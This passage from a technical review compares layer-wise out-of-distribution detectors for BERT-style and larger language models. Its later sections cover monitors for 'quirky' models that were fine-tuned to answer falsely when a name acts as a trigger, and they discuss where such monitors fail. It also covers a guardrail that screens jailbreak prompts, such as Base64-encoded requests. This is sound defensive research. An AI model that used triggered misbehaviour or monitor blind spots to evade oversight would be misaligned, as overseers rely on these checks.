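With a threshold that caught 95 percent of the unusual texts, MDF wrongly flagged 11.68 percent of normal film reviews and 65.87 percent of normal requests. An AUROC of 77 on requests is a large improvement on 65, but a detector that flags nearly two thirds of normal requests would be of little use.

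Detectors based on word prediction did much better on the same requests. Wu and colleagues used GPT-2-small, a decoder about the size of BERT-base, and scored each text by how improbable its words were on average.

| Detector | AUROC on requests | Normal requests flagged when 95% of unusual ones are caught |
|---|---|---|
| MDF with IMLM, BERT | 77.46 | 65.87 |
| MDF with in-domain training, GPT-2 | 72.03 | 74.29 |
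| Word prediction, GPT-2 fine-tuned on the normal requests | 89.76 | 33.77 |
| Word prediction, same design trained from scratch on them | 91.73 | 28.31 |
| Word prediction, trained from scratch with the fine-tuned model as teacher | 92.51 | 27.16 |

Two detectors started from the same pre-trained GPT-2 and used the same normal requests, but the one based on layer distances scored 72.03 and the one based on word predictions scored 89.76. So the choice of model doesn't explain the difference, and the information needed to find most of the unusual requests was available without labels. Much of it went unused in MDF.

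Text probability detects the unknown intents well here. This also weakens the explanation, based on Arora and colleagues' results, that single layers score poorly on requests because text probability is a weak signal of semantic shifts. Many of the unusual requests probably contain words or phrases rare in the 150 known intents, and a score for each word detects these more easily than a distance between averaged vectors.

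On AG News, a collection of news articles in four categories, Wu and colleagues treated one category at a time as normal and the other three as unusual. MDF beat their best word-prediction detector for science, sports and world news, but not for business. The researchers suggest MDF did better because article lengths vary more in this collection, which makes average word probabilities less stable.

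The number of reference texts could also explain it. AG News has 30,000 for each category, enough to estimate a 768 × 768 covariance matrix well. If the vectors are Gaussian, new normal texts would have an average squared distance of 788, close to the 768 of the reference texts. The religion posts in another collection, 20 Newsgroups, provide only 1,419 reference texts, and the same calculation gives an average of 1,680 for new normal texts. MDF scored 80.85 on that group.

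The smallest group in 20 Newsgroups has 577 reference texts, fewer than the 768 dimensions of a single layer, so its covariance matrices have no inverse. With a pseudo-inverse, every reference text would normally get the same distance at every layer, and the one-class SVM would have nothing to learn from. MDF's AUROC on this group was 62.26, with a standard deviation of 7.70 between runs, compared with at most 0.26 on the other five groups.

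## Other ways to combine layers, and the effect of fine-tuning

MDF is a form of score aggregation: it measures a distance at each layer and then combines the distances. The alternative is feature pooling, which first merges the layers' vectors and then computes a single anomaly score. Researchers have tested both approaches mostly on classifiers, which are models fine-tuned to sort texts into known classes. Fine-tuning changes some layers more than others, which may be the main reason using several layers helps.

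### What each approach loses

The earlier example with two strongly correlated layers and one number per layer shows how the methods differ. Feature pooling averages the two numbers and computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of that average. Score aggregation adds the squared distances at the two layers. The last column uses the full covariance matrix and loses no information.

| Text | Values at the two layers | Feature pooling | Score aggregation | Full covariance |
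|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2, 2 | 4.2 | 8 | 4.2 |
| Q | 2, −2 | 0 | 8 | 80 |
| R | 3, 0 | 2.4 | 9 | 47.4 |

Q is by far the most unusual text, but its two values cancel, so it looks perfectly typical after feature pooling, which keeps what the layers have in common and discards their differences. Score aggregation reflects Q's distance from the mean at both layers but, as before, doesn't distinguish Q from P, because it keeps only the size of the deviation at each layer and not its direction.

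Real vectors have 768 numbers, so complete cancellation is unlikely. Pooling is more likely to dilute a deviation, because one that appears at only one of twelve layers shrinks to a twelfth of its size in the average. BERT's skip connections limit this dilution by carrying much of a deviation on to later layers.

### Averaging every token and every layer

Chen, Bi and colleagues (2022), in *Holistic Sentence Embeddings for Better Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proposed the simplest kind of feature pooling, called Avg-Avg. It averages the token vectors at each layer, then averages the results over layers 1 to 12:

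*P* = [*P*(1) + … + *P*(12)] / 12, where *P*(*k*) is the mean of the token vectors at layer *k*

The detector then computes the class-wise Mahalanobis distance of *P*. This takes almost no extra computation, since the classifier produces all these vectors anyway.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa-base separately on four collections of normal texts: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDB), questions sorted by the type of answer they need (TREC), and newsgroup posts. The unusual texts came from other collections. The table gives the AUROC for one pair, short film reviews against newsgroup posts, and the averages over all the tests. The error rate is their version of FPR95.

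| Vector for each text | AUROC, one pair | AUROC, average | Error rate, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| [CLS], last layer | 90.48 | 96.74 | 17.42 |
| Mean of tokens, last layer | 93.17 | 97.04 | 14.82 |
| [CLS], all layers | 94.34 | 97.38 | 13.26 |
| Mean of tokens, layers 1 and 12 | 98.65 | – | – |
| Mean of tokens, all layers (Avg-Avg) | 99.99 | 99.25 | 3.12 |

Averaging over tokens or layers alone helps only a little, but doing both cuts the error rate by more than four fifths. A likely reason is that in the lowest layers the [CLS] vector contains little information about the text, so those layers add much more when the detector averages all the tokens. The best earlier method in the comparison had an error rate of 12.45 and needed a special training objective.

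The result for layers 1 and 12 suggests that a detector needs only a few layers. On that pair of collections, these two provide about 80 percent of the gain from using all twelve. Chen and colleagues also used the test results to find the best combination of each size. Performance levelled off at about four layers and peaked at seven, only 0.3 points above Avg-Avg. This agrees with the probing evidence, which gave more reason to use several widely spaced layers than to use all twelve.

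The average AUROC improved by 4.68 points for ALBERT (a smaller relative of BERT), 2.51 for RoBERTa-base and 0.95 for BERT-base. With BERT-base, Avg-Avg was slightly worse than the last layer's [CLS] vector when the normal texts were TREC questions.

It also depends heavily on the kind of unusual text. The first two tests in the table below are background shifts, where the style or subject changes but the task stays the same. The other two are semantic shifts, where the unusual texts belong to new classes.

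| Normal texts | Unusual texts | [CLS], last layer | Avg-Avg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | Long film reviews | 69.86 | 97.57 |
| Short film reviews | Customer reviews | 75.46 | 82.26 |
| Five news categories | Other news categories | 83.41 | 83.83 |
| Requests with known intents | Requests with other intents | 97.58 | 97.88 |

Adding layers barely helps to detect new classes. It improved detection of long film reviews by almost 28 points, but the detector could have separated them from the much shorter reviews largely by length. Chen and colleagues ran the ten probing tasks that Jawahar's group had used on the vectors of a RoBERTa fine-tuned on short film reviews. Avg-Avg raised accuracy on every task, but by far the most on sentence length, from 48.6 to 91.3. Detection of customer reviews improved by only 6.8 points.

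### Averaging layers and measuring depth

Colombo, Gomes and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Mahalanobis-Based Scores for Textual OOD Detection*, also average the layers, but their detector, TRUSTED, replaces Mahalanobis distance with data depth. Depth measures how central a point is in a cloud of reference points. To compute it, the detector draws a random direction *u*, projects all the reference texts and the new text *z* onto it, and counts how many reference texts lie on each side of the new one. It records the smaller share and averages the result over many directions:

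depth(*z*) = average over *u* of min{share of texts with *u*·*z*(*i*) ≤ *u*·*z*, share with *u*·*z*(*i*) > *u*·*z*}

If 10 percent of the reference texts lie below the new text in some direction and 90 percent lie above it, that direction contributes 0.1. The contribution is 0.5 if the new text is in the middle and 0 if it is beyond all the reference texts. A low average across directions therefore marks a text as unusual. TRUSTED uses only the reference texts from the class that the classifier predicts for the new text.

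Depth requires neither a Gaussian assumption nor the inverse of a covariance matrix, so it also works with few reference texts. But it uses only a text's rank along each direction, so a text just outside the cloud and a text far outside it both contribute 0 in that direction. Projections onto random directions also mostly reflect the directions in which normal texts vary a lot, so depth can miss a deviation in a low-variance direction that Mahalanobis distance would magnify.

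Colombo and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) on the same four types of normal text that Chen's group used. They varied the random seed and the length of training, which gave 1,440 configurations. The table shows the average AUROC.

| Vector for each text | Mahalanobis distance | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| All layers side by side | 90.4 | 96.1 |
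| Average of all layers | 81.2 | 97.0 (TRUSTED) |

With a threshold that catches 95 percent of unusual texts, TRUSTED wrongly flags 15.4 percent of normal ones, compared with 19.8 percent for Mahalanobis distance at the last layer. The advantage comes mostly from film reviews. When the normal texts are TREC questions, Mahalanobis distance at the last layer does better, with an AUROC of 99.0 against 97.6.

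In the table, averaging the layers lowers the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by almost 13 points, which contradicts Chen's finding that averaging helped, even with the [CLS] vector alone. Colombo and colleagues suggest that a Gaussian may fit averaged layers badly, but a poor fit should have hurt Chen's detector too.

The two groups may have estimated the covariance matrix differently, which could explain part of the conflict. Chen's group followed Podolskiy and colleagues, who estimate one matrix from all classes together. Colombo's formula compares a text with the reference texts of its predicted class. If the matrix also comes from that class alone, some datasets have too few texts per class. The 15,056 newsgroup training posts, for example, cover 20 classes, or about 750 per class, but inverting a matrix for 768 dimensions takes at least 769 texts. The last layer would have the same shortage,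 though, so either the shortage affects the averaged vectors more, or something else differs between the experiments.

### Learning the layer weights from examples of outliers

Score aggregation can give each layer's score its own weight. Kimin Lee and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2018. They computed the class-wise Mahalanobis distance *M*(*k*) at each layer and combined the distances in a weighted sum:

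score = *α*(1)·*M*(1) + … + *α*(*L*)·*M*(*L*)

Lee's method uses logistic regression, a standard way to separate two groups, to choose the layer weights that best distinguish normal images from a sample of outliers. Unlike MDF, which sets its weights from normal texts alone, it learns which layers reveal outliers, but only for the outliers in its sample. Colombo and colleagues object that designers often don't have such a sample.

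Even weights fitted to a sample of outliers may not suit other outliers. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) retested Lee's method on three groups of images.

| Images | Mahalanobis, one late layer | Mahalanobis, learned layer weights |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 83.5 | 98.4 |
| Industrial | 95.3 | 93.8 |
| Everyday photos (ImageNet) | 89.8 | 54.4 |

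The learned weights worked very well on medical images but did little better than guessing on everyday photos. They also varied with the sample of outliers used to fit them. Some samples of medical images favoured the lower layers and others the middle, while everyday photos favoured the upper layers. Two samples of fairly similar outliers gave different weights for everyday photos.

Other recent work on images tries to avoid fitting weights to outliers. Krumpl and colleagues scale each layer's vector to length 1, join the vectors end to end and fit a single model to the result. In *X-Mahalanobis*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) mix the layers using calculated importance weights, then measure Mahalanobis distance. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that the best combination of layers depended on the collection of normal images, and that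 adding too many layers made some models worse.

### Detecting unusual patterns of layer scores

A detector can also look for unusual patterns in the layer scores without examples of outliers. In *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection*, Darrin, Staerman and colleagues (2024) compute an anomaly score at every layer for each training text. They fit an ordinary anomaly detector to each text's list of scores, then use it to judge the list of a new text. When the scores depend on the class, they repeat this for every class and keep the lowest result, because a normal text needs to fit only one class.

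They tried three scores at each layer: Mahalanobis distance, depth, and cosine similarity to the most similar training text. They combined the layers' scores in several ways, including an isolation forest, which repeatedly picks a random layer and splits the texts at a random value of that layer's score until each text is separated from the others. Unusual texts take fewer splits to separate, so the number of splits measures how normal a text is.

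The tests use a new benchmark, MILTOOD-C, which has more than 25 collections of texts in English, French, German and Spanish. It arranges them into over 180 pairs, each with one collection as the normal texts and another as the unusual ones, such as requests to a bank and film reviews. The models tested are several versions of BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the normal texts. None of the pairs holds out some classes of a collection, as the test of unknown intents in CLINC150 does. One pair is hard to interpret because it treats TREC questions sorted into 6 types as normal and TREC questions sorted into 50 types as unusual, and these appear to be the same questions.

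The table gives the average AUROC. The columns are the scores computed at each layer, and the rows are the ways the detector combines the layers.

| Combination | Mahalanobis | Cosine | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 92 | 92 | 66 |
| Vectors merged first (feature pooling) | 80 | 93 | 74 |
| Mean of the layer scores | 74 | 93 | 84 |
| Mahalanobis distance of the list of scores | 90 | 93 | 81 |
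| Isolation forest on the list of scores | 94 | 94 | 89 |
| Depth of the list of scores | 81 | 99 | 82 |
| Best single layer, chosen from the test results | 95 | 97 | 90 |

The isolation forest is the most reliable combination, since it beats the last layer with all three scores. With Mahalanobis distance, it also lowers the share of normal texts wrongly flagged from 25 to 19 percent when the detector catches 95 percent of unusual ones. Fitting a second Gaussian to the layer distances reaches 90 here, below the last layer's 92, although it looked promising in the three-layer example.

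TRUSTED uses feature pooling with depth. This method's average AUROC is 74 on this benchmark, compared with 97.0 in Colombo's tests. The new benchmark has more languages and many more classes, up to 77 in its tables, which leaves fewer reference texts in each class. A method that looks best on four collections can therefore do badly on a wider range.

### Why a mean can do worse than one layer

With Mahalanobis distance, averaging the scores from all layers performs 18 points worse than using the last layer alone. As in the earlier sum over 12 layers, the layers that don't respond to the unusual texts add variation but no signal, and layers with widely spread scores add the most variation.

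Suppose two layers' scores vary independently. At the first layer, scores have a standard deviation of 10 and unusual texts score 20 points higher than normal ones on average, which gives an AUROC of 92. At the second, scores have a standard deviation of 40 and unusual texts score no higher than normal ones on average. Averaging the two scores gives an AUROC of 63. Dividing each score by its layer's standard deviation before averaging raises this to 84, which is still below the first layer's 92.

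Mahalanobis distance doesn't prevent this problem. It gives the reference texts the same average squared distance at every layer, but the spread can differ. The distances of new texts can also be much larger at some layers than at others, especially when a class has too few texts to estimate its covariance matrix well. Darrin and colleagues give each class its own matrix, and many of their classes are small. If the roughly 4,900 training questions in Colombo's version of TREC are split among the 50 question types, each type has about 100 on average.

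The isolation forest avoids the problem of scale because it splits one layer's scores at a time, within that layer's range. Multiplying all of one layer's scores by ten wouldn't change the result. Cosine similarity has a fixed range, which may be why a plain mean of cosine scores does slightly better than the last layer alone.

### What it means to beat the best layer

The last row of the table shows what Darrin and colleagues call an oracle, which uses the layer that best separated each pair of collections. A real detector can't do this, because it would have to know the unusual texts in advance. The oracle is therefore an upper limit for every method that picks a single layer. If a combination beats it, the layers together must provide information that none of them provides alone, which would be strong support for reading several layers.

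With Mahalanobis distance, no combination beats the oracle. The isolation forest comes close, at 94 against 95, and doesn't require choosing a layer, but the last layer alone reaches 92. The last layer is rarely the best one, as Darrin and colleagues say, but always using it scores only 3 points lower on average than choosing the best layer every time. This weakens the argument that designers need all the layers because they can't know the best one in advance, although an average can hide pairs on which the last layer does badly.

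Only cosine scores combined by depth or by a second cosine similarity beat the oracle, scoring 99 and 98 against its 97. The 99 needs checking because that detector seems to either succeed or fail completely. It wrongly flags 2 percent of normal texts on average, with a standard deviation of 15 points. That average and spread are possible only if the error rate is near 0 in about 98 percent of the tests and near 100 percent in the rest.

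The formula for the cosine score compares each training text with a training set that contains the same text, so the highest similarity is 1 at every layer. All training texts would then have identical lists of scores, and depth can't rank new texts against identical points. The experiment must have dealt with these self-matches somehow. If any normal test texts were also in the training set, they would match themselves perfectly and be easy to recognize as normal. Until someone rules this out, the isolation forest's result is the safer guide to what score aggregation can achieve.

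### Whether fine-tuning removes what other layers restore

Chen and colleagues attribute the benefit of using several layers to the effect of fine-tuning. Training a classifier adapts the last [CLS] vector to the classes, so the vector loses general information about language that would help detect unusual texts. Averaging over tokens and layers recovers this information.

Their probing results fit this explanation. After fine-tuning on short film reviews, the last [CLS] vector averages 56.3 percent accuracy on the ten probing tasks, while Avg-Avg averages 70.3 percent. In the results of Jawahar's group, the last [CLS] vector of frozen BERT averages about 71 percent on the same tasks. The models differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that Avg-Avg restores accuracy to about the level of a model without fine-tuning.

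Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, tested more directly which layers change. They fine-tuned BERT-base on three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), finding the answer to a question in a passage (SQuAD), and grammatical parsing. For each layer, they calculated the cosine similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning, then correlated the two sets of similarities. The correlation is 1 if the tokens have kept the same arrangement relative to one another.

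Fine-tuning on MNLI changed almost only the last layers, and the correlation with the original model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD model stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then moved away from it quickly. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the model from layer 4 or 5 upwards. A second experiment froze the lower layers during fine-tuning. Accuracy on MNLI hardly fell unless the last two layers were also frozen, so changes near the top were enough for this task.

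These results support half of Chen's explanation. The lower layers of a fine-tuned classifier are still close to those of the original model, so including them in the average adds representations that fine-tuning has barely changed. But Merchant and colleagues also found that fine-tuning removed little linguistic information. Their probes' scores usually fell by only 0.5 to 2 points on tasks such as part of speech and coreference, about as much as the scores varied between training runs.

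The two findings are compatible because the probes used different vectors. Merchant's group used the method of Tenney and colleagues, which takes the vectors of the sentence's tokens as input and can combine several layers. Chen's probes used one vector per text. The information can therefore remain elsewhere in the model even if it is missing from the last layer's [CLS] vector, which most detectors use.

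How the last layer arranges texts may matter as much as what information it holds. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, found that fine-tuning moves examples with different labels farther apart while largely preserving the original arrangement of the data. Uppaal and colleagues measured this separation in RoBERTa. The average vectors of the 20 newsgroups were about 1.5 degrees apart before fine-tuning and about 91 degrees apart after one round of it. They argue that texts from another domain then end up in the gaps between the classes, where they are harder to separate from normal texts.

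Merchant's group also found that fine-tuning changed the representations of Wikipedia sentences much less than those of texts from the task itself. This difference might help a detector if it moved normal texts away from unusual ones, but the experiment doesn't show whether that happened, because it compared similarities within each set of tokens. Wikipedia was part of BERT's original training text, so its sentences may behave differently from other unusual texts.

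### How well one frozen layer does

If fine-tuning causes the problem, a frozen model should need fewer layers. Uppaal and colleagues' results support this for texts from another domain. They detected such texts almost perfectly with one frozen layer of RoBERTa, and fine-tuning made the same layer worse. Fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 100.0 to 94.5 for separating newsgroup posts from RTE, a set of sentence pairs drawn from news and Wikipedia. It fell from 99.6 to 89.3 when long film reviews were normal and short ones were unusual.

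Detection worsened with further fine-tuning, even when the classifier no longer improved. On the film reviews, the AUROC fell from 95.1 after one round of fine-tuning to 89.3 after ten, while classification accuracy stayed at about 94 percent. Colombo and colleagues saw a similar decline for almost every combination of model and detector. Stopping the training early would therefore improve detection, in some cases without reducing accuracy.

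Avg-Avg also averages the tokens, which made almost no difference in the frozen model. Uppaal and colleagues got nearly perfect detection on newsgroup posts with both the token average and RoBERTa's start-of-text token. In Chen's fine-tuned models, however, the average AUROC for newsgroup posts rose from 96.75 with the last layer's [CLS] vector to 99.70 with Avg-Avg. One frozen layer seems to do about as well as twelve fine-tuned layers averaged together, though the unusual texts in the two studies overlap only in part.

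The MDF experiments left open how well a single layer would do with Mahalanobis distance. Uppaal's results suggest that one layer of frozen RoBERTa could have come close to MDF's score on film reviews, where the unusual texts came from other domains.

However, fine-tuning doesn't explain everything. Chen and colleagues also tested a RoBERTa version of Reimers and Gurevych's Sentence-BERT, which had already been trained to produce sentence vectors. The table gives the error rate for each collection of normal texts.

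| Model and vector | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | TREC questions | Newsgroup posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-BERT, last layer | 21.02 | 2.40 | 19.03 | 3.63 |
| Fine-tuned on the normal texts, last layer | 35.02 | 5.65 | 0.78 | 12.13 |
| Fine-tuned on the normal texts, Avg-Avg | 9.70 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.67 |

Fine-tuning made detection worse for three of the collections, as expected, but much better for the TREC questions. Avg-Avg on the fine-tuned model did better on all four than the last layer had before fine-tuning, so it did more than reverse the losses. Sentence-BERT's own training may also have removed some information from its last layer, which the other layers could then restore. Applying Avg-Avg to an ordinary frozen RoBERTa, on tests where the last layer doesn't already score near 100, would show whether using several layers helps without fine-tuning.

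Fine-tuning is most useful for detecting new classes within the same domain, as in Uppaal's test on news categories. Avg-Avg added almost nothing in Chen's similar test. For this kind of unusual text, whether the model has learned the known classes matters much more than how many layers the detector uses.

A designer who expects both kinds of unusual text could use the last layer of the fine-tuned classifier to detect new classes and a frozen copy of the model to detect other domains. Running two models takes about twice the computation. The classifier's lower layers could replace the frozen copy and take less computation, since fine-tuning often leaves them almost unchanged. However, fine-tuning on a task such as parsing would change more of them.

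## Choosing what to monitor in larger language models

The detectors described so far flag unusual text. The operator of a large generative model may worry more about unusual behaviour, such as a false answer to an ordinary question. Any encoder run beside the main model can detect unusual text, but a detector of unusual behaviour has to use the main model's own layers, because behaviour depends on how that model processes the text.

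### Models trained to answer in two ways

To test such a detector, researchers need models with known faults. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and to follow a faulty rule when it contains the name Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so he rejects 12 + 7 = 19 and accepts 12 + 7 = 29. In another task, the model judges whether a city is in the Northern Hemisphere, and Bob says yes if the city lies east of Greenwich, which is correct for Tokyo but wrong for New York. They fine-tuned eight base models separately on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 quirky models.

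The detector uses a linear probe at every layer, trained on Alice's easy questions to predict the right answer. Each probe outputs log-odds, which are positive for one answer and negative for the other. Joining the outputs from all layers gives a short vector, and the anomaly score is that vector's Mahalanobis distance from the mean for Alice's easy questions. The covariance also comes from those questions alone, so the detector is fitted without any of Bob's questions. It must then distinguish Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard ones. Easy and hard questions are the easiest and hardest quarters of each task.

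MDF also reduces each layer to one number, but that number measures only the size of a deviation. Here, the number represents the answer that the layer indicates, and the full covariance matrix describes which answers normally occur together. Mallen and colleagues found that in Bob's prompts, probes on middle layers usually still indicated the correct answer, while probes on later layers sometimes matched the model's false output. Such disagreement would be rare in Alice's prompts, which may be why the distance works.

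Of seven kinds of probe, the best two each had an average AUROC of 95 over 11 tasks, and the worst had 90. One of the best two scored above 99 on eight tasks and 88, 83 and 79 on the other three. On those three, the models hardly behaved differently for Alice and Bob, so scores that far above chance (50) suggest that the detector may have responded partly to the name.

Despite the high AUROC, the detector also has a problem with its threshold, which Mallen and colleagues mention in a footnote. The reference questions are easy, but the detector has to accept correct answers to hard ones too. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every group and average 0 for Alice's easy questions, 2 for her hard ones and 4.3 for Bob's hard ones. The AUROC for separating Alice's hard questions from Bob's is 95, but a threshold that accepts 95 percent of the easy questions flags 64 percent of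 Alice's hard ones.

### More names and more kinds of detector

Mechanistic anomaly detection flags cases in which a model's internal processing differs from normal, without assuming what caused the difference. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) made the name a less useful clue by replacing Alice and Bob with 16 names of each type. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on these names. The reference data used four Alice-like names and easy questions. The test data used the 12 other names of each type and hard questions, so a new name no longer implied odd behaviour.

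When detection used a Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's layer representations, the extra names made it much worse on many tasks and better only on modular addition. The scores from the two-name version therefore probably reflected the names in part.

Johnston's group tried several features besides the layer representations, which they call activations. Attribution features estimate how much changing each attention head would shift the model's choice between "yes" and "no". Probe-shift features estimate how much changes inside the network could reduce the accuracy of a probe that predicts the model's answers. The group also tested sparse autoencoder features and a normalizing flow, a network that transforms the activations into a simpler distribution. Another detector measured how much rephrasing the question changed the answer, and a final one applied a probe trained on common misconceptions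 to the activations.

Their main alternative to Mahalanobis distance was the local outlier factor, which compares the density of reference points around an input with the density around its neighbours. With activations, it averaged an AUROC of 84.6 on Mistral and 76.2 on Llama, compared with 81.6 and 74.1 for Mahalanobis distance. The best detector on Mistral that used only reference data reached 85.2. The misconception probe reached 64.2, and rephrasing reached 50.6.

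The table gives the local outlier factor's results for each task, with the layers combined. An asterisk marks tasks on which the model failed to learn the odd behaviour. Johnston and colleagues give two different lists of Llama's failures, so tasks in the table that appear on either list have an asterisk.

| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
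|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99.9 | 98.1 | 100 | 98.2 |
| Subtraction | 99.9 | 97.4 | 100 | 93.1 |
| Multiplication | 99.3 | 90.0 | 91.9 | 89.6 |
| Modular addition | 99.9* | 88.5* | 100 | 91.2 |
| Squaring | – | 96.6 | 91.5 | 94.1 |
| City population | 98.7 | 90.9 | 58.1 | 47.9 |
| City hemisphere | 84.6 | 85.3 | 58.3* | 53.7* |
| Language inference | 51.3 | 95.7 | 55.8* | 55.3* |
| Science questions | 61.9 | 64.2 | 57.2* | 41.0* |
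| Sentiment | 65.8 | 43.2 | 48.8 | 65.9 |

No detector worked on every task and both models. Arithmetic was easy throughout, but a detector that found nearly all of Mistral's odd answers about city populations did little better than guessing on Llama. Attribution succeeded on language inference with Mistral, where activations failed, but it did worse than activations on sentiment. A simple combination of the two kinds of feature didn't improve the results.

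The science questions were an unfair test because nearly all the easy reference questions had the answer "true" and nearly all the hard test questions had the answer "false". As a result, even the normal test questions looked unusual.

Johnston and colleagues write that they excluded models without odd behaviour, but their averages match the individual results only if those models are included. Leaving out the starred tasks changes the activation averages to 82.7 for Mistral and 84.3 for Llama, so Mistral no longer leads. But five of Llama's seven remaining tasks are arithmetic, compared with three of Mistral's eight, so Llama's odd behaviour still seems harder to detect outside arithmetic.

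Two results suggest that the detectors responded to the type of name more than to the faulty reasoning. Detection on Mistral scored 99.9 for modular addition, even though the model had hardly learned to behave oddly on that task. The Mahalanobis detector also did about as well when Alice's and Bob's rules gave the same answer (AUROC 82.8) as when they gave different answers (79.0). A monitor that flags suspicious contexts could still be useful, but flagging a context isn't the same as detecting a wrong answer.

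### One layer against all of them

Johnston and colleagues also combined the anomaly scores from different layers, but they don't say how. Their tables list the single best layer for each detector, or the combination if it did better. Averaging the results over tasks gives the comparison missing for MDF.

| Detector | Average single layer | Best single layer | Layers combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, activations, Mahalanobis | 70.6 | 76.9 (layer 10) | 74.1 |
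| Mistral, probe shift, local outlier factor | 80.3 | 85.7 (layer 28) | 85.2 |
| Mistral, activations, local outlier factor | 74.9 | – | 84.6 |
| Mistral, activations, quantum entropy | 80.6 | – | 93.6 |

Combining layers beat the average layer every time, by 3.5 to 13 points. It also beat each individual layer in the two rows without a best-layer figure, but lost slightly to one layer in the other two. Johnston's group apparently used the test results to identify the best layers, which gives those layers an unrealistic advantage. Combining all the layers is therefore a reasonable safeguard against picking a bad one, but a well-chosen layer can do just as well.

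The quantum entropy score had access to more data than the other three detectors. It used unlabelled test inputs to find the direction in which those inputs varied most compared with the reference data, and gave that direction extra weight. An operator could do the same with stored requests, but only after the system has been running for a while.

### Distances that flag unreliable answers

Bob's mistakes are artificial, but ordinary language models also give false answers without any trigger. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) uses distances at every layer to find them. The reference data are the tokens from the model's correct answers. For a new answer, the method computes the squared Mahalanobis distance of each token at each layer and averages over the tokens, which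 gives a vector with one distance per layer. Because the distances at different layers are highly correlated, the method compresses this vector to ten numbers. A linear regression then predicts the answer's quality from these numbers.

Measuring each token's distance and then averaging the distances worked much better than averaging the token vectors first and measuring the distance of the result, which was usually no better than guessing. This fits the earlier calculation, in which averaging the vectors hid one odd token.

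The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The score measures how much the remaining answers improve when the operator discards the least trusted ones first. It is 0 for discarding at random and 1 for discarding in a perfect order. The baseline is the probability the model assigns to its answer, which takes no extra work to compute.

| Task | Layer distances | Answer probability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
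| Multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU) | 0.623 | 0.405 | 0.836 |
| School maths problems (GSM8k) | 0.587 | 0.380 | 0.618 |
| Questions that invite misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.230 | 0.277 | 0.361 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 0.293 | 0.687 | 0.708 |
| Science reading (SciQ) | 0.385 | 0.582 | 0.178 |

Layer distances worked better than the output probability on two of these tasks and worse on three. Combining the two worked best on every task except SciQ, where it did worse than either alone. So the distances contain some information the output probability lacks, but they don't replace it.

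Middle layers mostly gave the best distances. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) tested each of the six decoder layers in a German-to-English translation model. Its score measures how narrowly the model concentrates at each layer, using a transport distance, which is the least movement needed to turn one distribution into another. In detecting translations with no support in the source text, the score had an AUROC of 58.4 at the first layer, 94.6 at the third and 75.0 at the last. At the last layer, it ranked two other kinds of bad translation backwards, with AUROCs of 46.1 and 37.4, although each reached about 67 at some other layer. A plain sum over layers would include the last layer's misleading scores.

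Other studies also favour the middle of the network. *HaluNet* (2025) compared the lower, middle and upper thirds of two models on three sets of questions, and the middle third was best in five of the six cases. But *What do Geometric Hallucination Detection Metrics Actually Measure?* (2026) found that the best layers depended on the subject, with layers 30 and 31 best for mathematics and layers 14 to 16 best for history and counting. This variation supports premise 4, since the operator of a general assistant doesn't know which subject the next false answer will be about.

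The evidence on combining layers is also mixed for larger models. In *HalluTracer*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a truthfulness probe at each layer and averaged the outputs. This average predicted false statements better than the probe from a single layer chosen using the training data, and fitting a separate weight for each layer changed the AUROC by at most 0.72 points. But in *Listen to the Layers* (2026), a score that measured disagreement between layers worked best on layers 10 to 21 of Llama 3 8B and worst when computed over all layers.

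A likely explanation is that Guo's probes were trained on labels. Training gives every probe's output the same meaning and keeps it small when the layer has little useful information. With an untrained distance or disagreement score, an uninformative layer adds as much variation as a useful one.

### A guardrail that reads one layer

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a much simpler system, which screens prompts before they reach a company's chatbot. It is a 137-million-parameter GPT-2, fine-tuned to classify prompts as safe or unsafe, and it also looks for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. To find them, it averages the token vectors of the second-to-last layer and measures the Mahalanobis distance from that average to the nearer of two class means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. The model learned to separate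 jailbreaks from ordinary prompts through training that included 17,176 jailbreak prompts.

The test used ten kinds of jailbreak, including requests encoded in Base64 or hidden in program code. The detector caught 95.5 percent of them, and 96.8 percent of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. These figures imply that it also flagged about 33 of the 954 ordinary prompts, or 3.5 percent. Yang and colleagues had set the threshold to flag 1 percent of the training prompts, so a threshold taken from the reference data again caused more false alarms than intended.

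One layer is enough for this task, but the task is fairly easy. A Base64 string shares almost no vocabulary with an English question, so a detector that only counted words might also find it. Yang's group didn't compare layers, so we can't tell from their results whether the second-to-last layer was a good choice.

### What it costs to read every layer

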